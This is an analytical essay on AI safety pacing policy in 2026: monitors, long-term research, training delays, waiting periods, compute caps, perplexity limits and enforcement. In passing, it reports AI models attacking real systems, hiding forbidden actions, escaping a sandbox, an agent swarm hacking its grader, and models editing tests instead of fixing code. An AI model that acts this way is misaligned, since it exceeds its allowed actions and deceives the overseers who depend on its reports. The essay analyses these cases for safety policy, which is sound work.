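Lindsey gives good reasons for the change. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning may soon miss more, because Mythos 5.2, like OpenAI's Astra, can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing its reasoning down. Anthropic's models have also attacked real systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" at the time. Explaining a model completely has proved difficult. Tools that translate its internal activity into text are more practical, and Anthropic already bases some of the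 monitors it uses on them, though the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

There is also a scientific case for the shorter horizon, because a research programme that won't be tested for ten years can go wrong for that long without anyone noticing.

The argument against choosing projects that pay off within 18 months is that people can already see most of the problems those projects address. A team that chooses this way will be better prepared for the next version of a known failure than for an unfamiliar one. Part of Anthropic's reasoning is also reactive, since the team needs to investigate incidents that have already happened. The part about monitoring is more forward-looking, because Lindsey's team is preparing for a method to get worse before it stops working.

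Anthropic may also have changed course too soon. Early interpretability researchers found neurons that seemed to do unrelated jobs, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many researchers concluded that networks represent unrelated ideas with the same neuron when they have too few neurons, which would make them very hard to read directly. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that much of the confusion came from ordinary flaws in the early networks and in the tools for studying them. Researchers could interpret almost none of the neurons in the last layer of one early image model. He reports that in a model with a better architecture but the same size and training data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

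Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis. Even if each neuron makes sense on its own, the whole network could still be hard to understand. But if he is right, the prospects for full understanding improved just as two leading labs were giving it less priority. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in this work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire.

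The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is doing long-term research that aims to estimate how likely a model is to fail in rare, catastrophic ways before it does so. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how ARC hopes this will work. Researchers would watch for structure forming in the model during training and use it to improve a mathematical estimate of the model's behaviour. They would then use that estimate to calculate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and train the model to reduce that probability.

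If a model fails catastrophically once in a billion uses, ten million test runs have a 99 percent chance of finding nothing. ARC's method could in principle still detect the danger, but it doesn't yet work on frontier models, and a manager who demanded results in 18 months might never fund it.

The 18-month horizon is reasonable for one team at a company that thinks AI could automate research as soon as early 2027, but it becomes much riskier if every team adopts it. Outside organisations such as ARC can do some of the long-term work, but they have less access to frontier models and fewer chips to study them with. A board member could ask who at the lab, if anyone, is allowed to spend three years on a problem that hasn't appeared yet.

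### Did alignment have to wait for capable models?

Amodei defends late safety work on more fundamental grounds. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" then, because nobody had a good answer to what labs would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

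Some safety problems can't be studied until models are capable enough to exhibit them. For example, researchers can't measure how a model behaves when it knows it is being tested if the model can't recognise a test. Jan Leike, who had strong reasons to want a larger alignment effort, also thought in 2023 that no existing method was ready to run at scale.

But people had foreseen a good deal. In 2012, 14 years before OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom published work on controlling a powerful AI by confining it.

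Amodei had worked on some of these problems himself. In his November essay, he says he was trying to understand and address AI's risks as early as 2016, and links to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper he wrote that year with Chris Olah and others. One of its problems was reward hacking, in which an AI earns its reward without doing the job. The paper gives the hypothetical example of a cleaning robot that shuts off its own vision so that it can't see any mess. Also in 2016, Amodei and Jack Clark described a real example at OpenAI, where an AI playing a boat-racing game learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. Models that edit the test instead of fixing the program do much the same thing.

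Weak systems were also useful for finding remedies. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei and Leike, used human feedback to train systems to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Those systems were far weaker than the models of 2023, but the same method was later used to train the first AI assistants. Biologists similarly learned a great deal about human genes, though nothing about psychology, by studying bacteria.

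The break-in at Hugging Face involved both a long-known safety problem and a newer one. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the "grader" that was scoring them. The attack on the grader was reward hacking, which he had helped describe ten years earlier. The collective self-sacrifice would have been very hard to study in 2023, because that year's models couldn't work together in this way.

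With extra time, labs could also have built isolated test networks, tested their shutdown systems, improved their security and written harder evaluations, none of which requires a model that can deceive anyone.

Amodei's argument also implies that there is little time for the research he wants. He thinks today's models have only recently become worth studying, and worries that within six to 12 months a swarm could be capable of taking over the internet. If both are true, alignment researchers have a year or two between the first useful experiments and the first catastrophic risks. That supports his call to slow down now, and makes the preparation labs could have done earlier more valuable, because they would have less to build in that time.

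### Lateness that labs could have avoided

A lab could have avoided responding late to a problem if someone had already described it and the remedy didn't require a stronger model than the lab had. Only some of the problems of 2025 and 2026 clearly meet both conditions.

| Late safety work | Had anyone described the problem? | Did the remedy need a stronger model? | Could the lab have avoided being late? |
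|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping models under test off the internet | Yes, by 2012 | No | Yes |
| Making sure an automatic shutdown works | Yes | No, a harmless test job is enough | Yes |
| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | Yes, by 2016 | Partly, since a weak model may not find the loophole | Partly |
| Writing tasks hard enough to measure new models | Yes, the trend was visible | Partly | Mostly |
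| Measuring how awareness of tests changes behaviour | In outline | Yes | Not at first |

Whether a lab has a good excuse for not measuring a safety problem can change as models improve. Labs had a good excuse for not measuring the effect of test awareness in 2023, but no longer had one by late 2026, when models mentioned being tested in around half of some samples.

Competition and money mostly explain the first two rows. Engineers know how to build an isolated network, but building one takes them away from the next model and may delay its tests. The weakness of earlier models explains more of the last row. The difficulty of measuring safety affects every row, because a manager can't easily see the benefit of a shutdown system until it fails.

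An auditor can often separate these causes by comparing the date when someone at the lab first wrote the problem down with the date when someone got the people and chips to work on it. Suppose a lab's engineers asked for an isolated test network in March and got it in August, after a break-in. They already knew in March what to build, so the five-month delay wasn't caused by waiting for a more capable model.

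## Changing the schedule: delays, waiting periods and minimum shares

A lab can help safety work catch up by slowing its capability work or by giving safety work more people and chips. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) treats safety progress, the ability to measure risk, and the ability to restrain capability as separate things that developers need. In November 2026, Anthropic postponed training its next model, promised to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, and moved researchers into safety work.

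### Delaying one training run

Amodei announced the delay on 30 November, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had decided that its security and alignment weren't yet good enough for the next generation of models, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks (main passage quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by then.

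Just before pretraining is a good time to stop because there are no weights to steal yet. Amodei also wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. That makes it different from most of the year's pauses, although it came only a few months after Anthropic's own containment failures.

If the new model would raise Anthropic's sales by 10 percent, the delay could cost nearly $800 million. Yet Anthropic's shares, which had been listed for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's trading in a new stock can't show that investors like delays, but it doesn't support the fear that they would punish one.

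Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the delay was real. One suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining a set of models and already planned to spend the next few weeks on post-training. Another replied that someone would probably blow the whistle if such a publicly announced pause were fake. An auditor could ask for a training schedule written before the decision, a log of what Anthropic used the chips for instead, and the standard it plans to apply in January.

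Even a real delay may not slow Anthropic much. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports an estimate from the AI Futures Project's simulation that a six-week delay to pretraining would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, but the effect is small because the lab's other research continues during the delay.

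Suppose the postponed run would have taken 90 days, and during the six-week delay researchers find ways to do it with 20 percent less computing. The run then takes 72 days and finishes 24 days late instead of 42. In the meantime, the lab can keep improving its existing models with reinforcement learning and using them to do research, so its overall progress may be delayed by much less than 24 days.

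But the estimate is about when the dangers arrive. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve security and alignment, and its safety staff get the full six weeks for that.

Moving researchers to safety work speeds it up and slows the capability work they leave. Roger Dearnaley, another commenter on the post, read Amodei's essay as describing a move of "a significant number" of researchers. Every 100 people moved would be about 2 percent of Anthropic's staff of more than 5,000.

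Someone who has spent years making training more efficient may need months to become useful in alignment after a transfer. A lab can also easily fake a transfer by keeping the same person on the same work under a new manager. An auditor could compare what the transferred staff were working on before the move and six months afterwards, and check whether their computing budget moved with them. The budget matters because a team can have staff and a mandate and still struggle to get chips, as OpenAI's Superalignment team did.

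### Making every new model wait

A waiting period bars a lab from using a model to build stronger ones for a fixed time after training it. Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first and to let an agency lengthen it substantially. It would apply to any frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities". The rule would not stop customers or safety researchers from using the model in the meantime. Anthropic's own 14-day waiting period is an experiment.

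Lifland gives estimates for two milestones: an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research, and an AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Waiting period for every new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

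These are medians of very wide distributions. The figures for the longer wait also assume, generously, that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A two-week wait could matter more than a one-time six-week delay to a single run, because the wait applies to every model. It also interrupts the process that worries people most, in which each model speeds up the work on its successor. Suppose each new model doubles the speed of research. During a 14-day wait, the lab keeps using the old model and does work that would have taken seven days with the new one. This sets the lab back seven days per model, or 28 days after four models.

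The wait also guarantees testers a period before a model starts shaping its successors. A fourteen-day wait would match the time METR has recently had with Anthropic's models, and a sixty-day wait would be long enough to build some new tests. But a lab could let the two weeks pass without giving anyone access.

The easiest way around the rule is to improve models in small steps. If a lab treats any gain under 5 percent as insignificant, ten gains just below that threshold compound to about 63 percent with no wait. Staff could also use the new model for "product" work that later helps train the next one. Dean and Larsen think their compute logs could help verify a waiting period, since they would record which model launched each research job.

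A lab that waits also has a better model than the one it uses for research. If it drops the rule under pressure, it can start using the better model the same day. People who study pacing call this stored-up progress an overhang.

Amodei and the AI Futures Project both like waiting periods, but Lifland wants them to be longer than 90 days.

### Capping capability research

Dean and Larsen would slow development by limiting the share of a lab's compute that goes to capability work. In their illustration, that share drops from 66 to 20 percent, and most of the freed compute goes to customers.

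| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer traffic | 19% | 51% |
| Misuse classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Research that doesn't advance capability | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

This is easier on a lab's finances than shutting down the chips. The lab keeps its data centres busy and can sell nearly three times as much computing power, if customers want that much. Safety research could also nearly triple, though the lab would need people with good ideas for using the chips.

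The effect of even a cut this large would fade as the lab bought more chips. If total compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a lab under the 20 percent cap would return to its earlier level of compute for capability research after about ten months. It would still be well behind where it would have been without the cap.

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a stricter cap of 15 percent, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. They use that term for the period when AI improves AI so quickly that progress speeds up enormously. They don't think a year would be enough to prevent an AI takeover, so they want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

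A cap creates an overhang too, because a lab can switch its chips back to capability research. The cap also depends on labs labelling their capability work honestly.

The AI Futures Project has also proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research that outsiders can inspect. If a lab only had to cap its capability research, it could spend all the compute this frees on customers. A minimum for safety research prevents that, but it wouldn't slow capability research by itself, because the lab could meet it by taking chips from customers.

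### What a larger safety share might buy

Gan compares these options in a mathematical model of a lab during its most dangerous period. The period runs from when AI can automate coding to when it can outperform top experts, which takes 18 months at full speed. The lab divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers. A regulator wants to minimise the chance that humans permanently lose control of AI, while limiting losses to customers and delaying no stage of capability by more than 12 months.

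Danger comes from two sources in Gan's model. One is the time a lab spends with an AI model of a given capability, because each month brings new chances for it to escape or for someone to misuse it. The other is each step up in capability, however slowly the lab takes it. Gan adds the two and multiplies the sum by e^(−S), where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Raising S by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) halves every later danger.

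Safety knowledge grows by about 0.086 a month when safety gets 5 percent of all compute. Half of that learning would happen with no dedicated compute, for instance because staff learn from watching models in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so each extra chip helps less than the one before. These rates follow from Gan's formulas:

| Safety's share of all compute | Speed of learning | Time for new knowledge to halve the danger |
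|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.00 | 8.0 months |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 months |
| 14.8% | 1.36 | 5.9 months |
| 20% | 1.50 | 5.4 months |

Quadrupling safety's share makes learning only 50 percent faster, so a 20 percent pledge that quadruples the share would not produce four times as much safety.

Gan then lets the regulator move compute from customers to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the services they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service. If the full transfer is spread evenly, safety's share rises from 5 to 14.8 percent and the customers' share falls from 45 to 35.2 percent. Capability research keeps its 50 percent, and every new capability arrives on time.

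The regulator does better by spending more of the safety compute early, because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the risks that follow. Customers also lose less, because the early models are less useful to them. Early spending lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent when the starting risk is lower.

The policy does about equally well in both cases, although the drop from 75 to 51 percent looks much bigger than the drop from 25 to 14 percent. It removes nearly half of the total hazard, H, which falls from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first case and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. Gan converts H into a probability with the formula P = 1 − e^(−H).

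All these results depend on assumed numbers. The 75 percent risk comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, as does the judgement that a 12-month pause at the start would cut it to 40 percent. Gan chose the model's rate of learning to match that judgement. The model therefore assumes that safety research works about this well and can't test whether it does. Gan describes the results as a conditional scenario, not an estimate of real probabilities.

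The baseline also assumes that safety knowledge keeps its value as models grow stronger, which is doubtful because reading a model's chain of thought is already becoming less reliable. It also assumes that the danger ends after 18 months and that the lab follows the regulator's allocation without trying to cheat.

The more robust lesson may be where to take the compute from. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives, but it also delays the better models that customers want. In Gan's baseline, the lab should take compute only from customers if it can give them most of its research chips once the dangerous period is over. Otherwise, it should take compute from capability research as well.

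The answer also changes if a lab already spends more than about 64 percent of its compute on research. Gan interprets Anthropic's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 percent of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. If so, capability research would be the cheaper source of extra safety compute at Anthropic.

### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist would set limits on how good pretrained models may become, regardless of how much the lab spends building them. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Perplexity expresses the same thing as a number of choices. A perplexity of 2 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a coin toss.

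*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most of a modern model's intelligence comes from getting better at predicting text, which is what perplexity measures. Developers could therefore use perplexity as a shared measure of progress. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central proposal. Developers would agree on a level they won't cross until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's reasoning. They would then set the next limit and milestone.

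Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Most safety frameworks need someone to name a dangerous ability in advance and write a test for it. A limit on loss is attractive because it could stop a lab before it reaches an ability that nobody thought to test.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December that loss is an excellent research tool but has three drawbacks as a limit. One, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that loss leaves out everything a model learns in reinforcement learning. Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models and a combined capability score. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds the comparison between GPT-4o and o3.

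| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, although o3 was more capable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same problem on a larger scale. OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all the progress came from post-training and the move to reasoning models. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss would have allowed almost all of that progress.

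Pachocki's defenders can reply that OpenAI's pretraining started improving quickly again with GPT-5.3 and that the gain was huge by GPT-6.2, so a limit would now restrain actual progress.

Kaplan's other two objections concern how labs would respond. A lab could easily adjust its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Labs could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

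*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an absurd but clear example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its measured perplexity would be infinite. An auditor would notice that trick, but detecting a subtler one might require reading the training code and data, or training the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

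Comparing companies is also difficult. Models read text in pieces called tokens, and Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens than OpenAI's do. If two models predict a passage equally well, but one divides it into 100 tokens and the other into 130, the second has a loss per token about 23 percent lower. A limit on loss per token would therefore stop Anthropic first, even if its models predicted text no better than OpenAI's. An outside body could fix this problem by measuring every model's total loss on the same texts and dividing by the number of characters.

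A limit on loss would also let better training methods accumulate unused. Larsen and colleagues worry that someone could steal these methods, or that a company could catch up very quickly once the limit was lifted. They still favour the proposal, though they prefer other ways of pacing and would also want limits on research into pretraining methods. They note that Pachocki doesn't say who would judge whether a developer had kept to the limit.

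Kaplan doesn't reject the idea either. He would track loss along with a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Pachocki also wrote of limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", so the two scientists disagree less than it first appears.

### Requiring a safety case first

Amodei also wants to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capabilities unless safety and security have improved to match. This proposal comes closest to answering the complaint that safety work can't stop anything, because capability work would have to wait for a good safety argument.

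*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues that a rule of this kind would take effect too late. It compares the rule to driving towards a cliff and planning to stop near the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is may find that the brakes are weaker than expected. Blocking dangerous deployments also wouldn't prevent the theft of research methods from a lab with poor security.

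Westover's other objection is that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a dangerously capable model is safe. Auditors would have to make judgement calls under great pressure to let development continue, and companies might carry on as before with the auditors' approval. Compute caps and waiting periods avoid this problem because they apply whether or not anyone has proved that a model is dangerous, but this also means they will sometimes delay a safe model.

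### Who would enforce it

A lab can drop any of these measures if nobody outside it is checking. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a lab with something like an employee's access, could see whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun working with them. OpenAI's published protocols cover a secure on-site workspace, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, disputes and the publication of findings.

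Evaluators could do much of the checking described so far. They could see when staff first used a new model for research, or ask an engineer whether a training run was really ready in November. They can report what they find, but they have no power to stop a run. Under a voluntary scheme, the lab could also ask them to leave, so Amodei wants legislation to require evaluators at every frontier lab.

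Amodei would also let the government block any release, training or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that limits arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland agrees the government should have this power, but thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of measuring risk is so weak.

The US government has already delayed models without such a procedure. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full rollout of GPT-5.6. It described the administration as acting with few rules and little transparency. These cases show that a government can hold back a release, but labs can learn very little from them about how to get the next model cleared for release.

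The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The six include no Chinese labs. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work a month before the standards are settled.

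Antitrust law makes it risky for American labs to coordinate, because competitors generally may not agree to hold back their products. In September, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work needn't wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

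Pachocki's common limits carry more legal risk than Anthropic's delay and 14-day wait, which are decisions by one company. Under common limits, rivals would be agreeing on how capable their products may become, though Kaplan describes the proposal as one that each lab could adopt individually. A cap or waiting period set by law would largely avoid this risk.

### Pausing, pacing or carrying on

*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* points out that the lab employees who signed July's letter asked for the means to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

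Amodei goes further and wants labs to slow down now, but considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and AI's benefits are so large. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, also prefers pacing to a pause, since a country that stops may have to start again from a worse position. But Leicht complains that nobody has settled what pacing means. Supporting the idea is much easier than defending any one of its flawed mechanisms.

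Lifland thinks pacing on this scale is far too little. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. The pause would allow more time and show China that the United States was serious about an international deal. If China refused and seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

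The size of the American labs' lead limits how much they can slow down alone. Amodei says their models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A 14-day waiting period would use up little of that lead, but a year's delay from a compute cap might use up all of it. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slowing American labs would slow Chinese labs too, because the Chinese labs would have weaker American models to copy and fewer advances to steal. That is plausible for a lab that relies on copying, but less so for one that does its own research well.

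Dearnaley's comment explains why a careful lab might refuse to stop alone. If AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when that lab builds it quickly, but a 60 percent chance when a rival does, the lab would lower everyone's chances by stopping. The argument is only as reliable as those two estimates, and every lab has a reason to believe that it is the careful one. The argument also does not apply to a pause that covers the rivals, which is what Lifland wants to negotiate.

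Others think slowing down would do more harm than good. Kahn (2026) covered the investor David Sacks's complaint that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences, and answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. In wolajacy's view, AI's rapid progress depends on a wave of investment, so a pause would probably scare off investors and bring on an AI winter, a long period with little funding or progress. Restarting would then be very hard.

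In *Live disagreements with people around me*, KatjaGrace (2026) thinks people are very unlikely to forget about a technology this valuable, and that too much regulation would do minuscule harm compared with too little. She compares the opposing view to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again.

Events in 2026 support Grace's view on short pauses. OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training and restarted within weeks, and Anthropic later raised $81 billion in the largest stock-market listing on record. Investors who stay through a pause of a few weeks might still leave during one of several years, which is closer to what Lifland thinks alignment needs.
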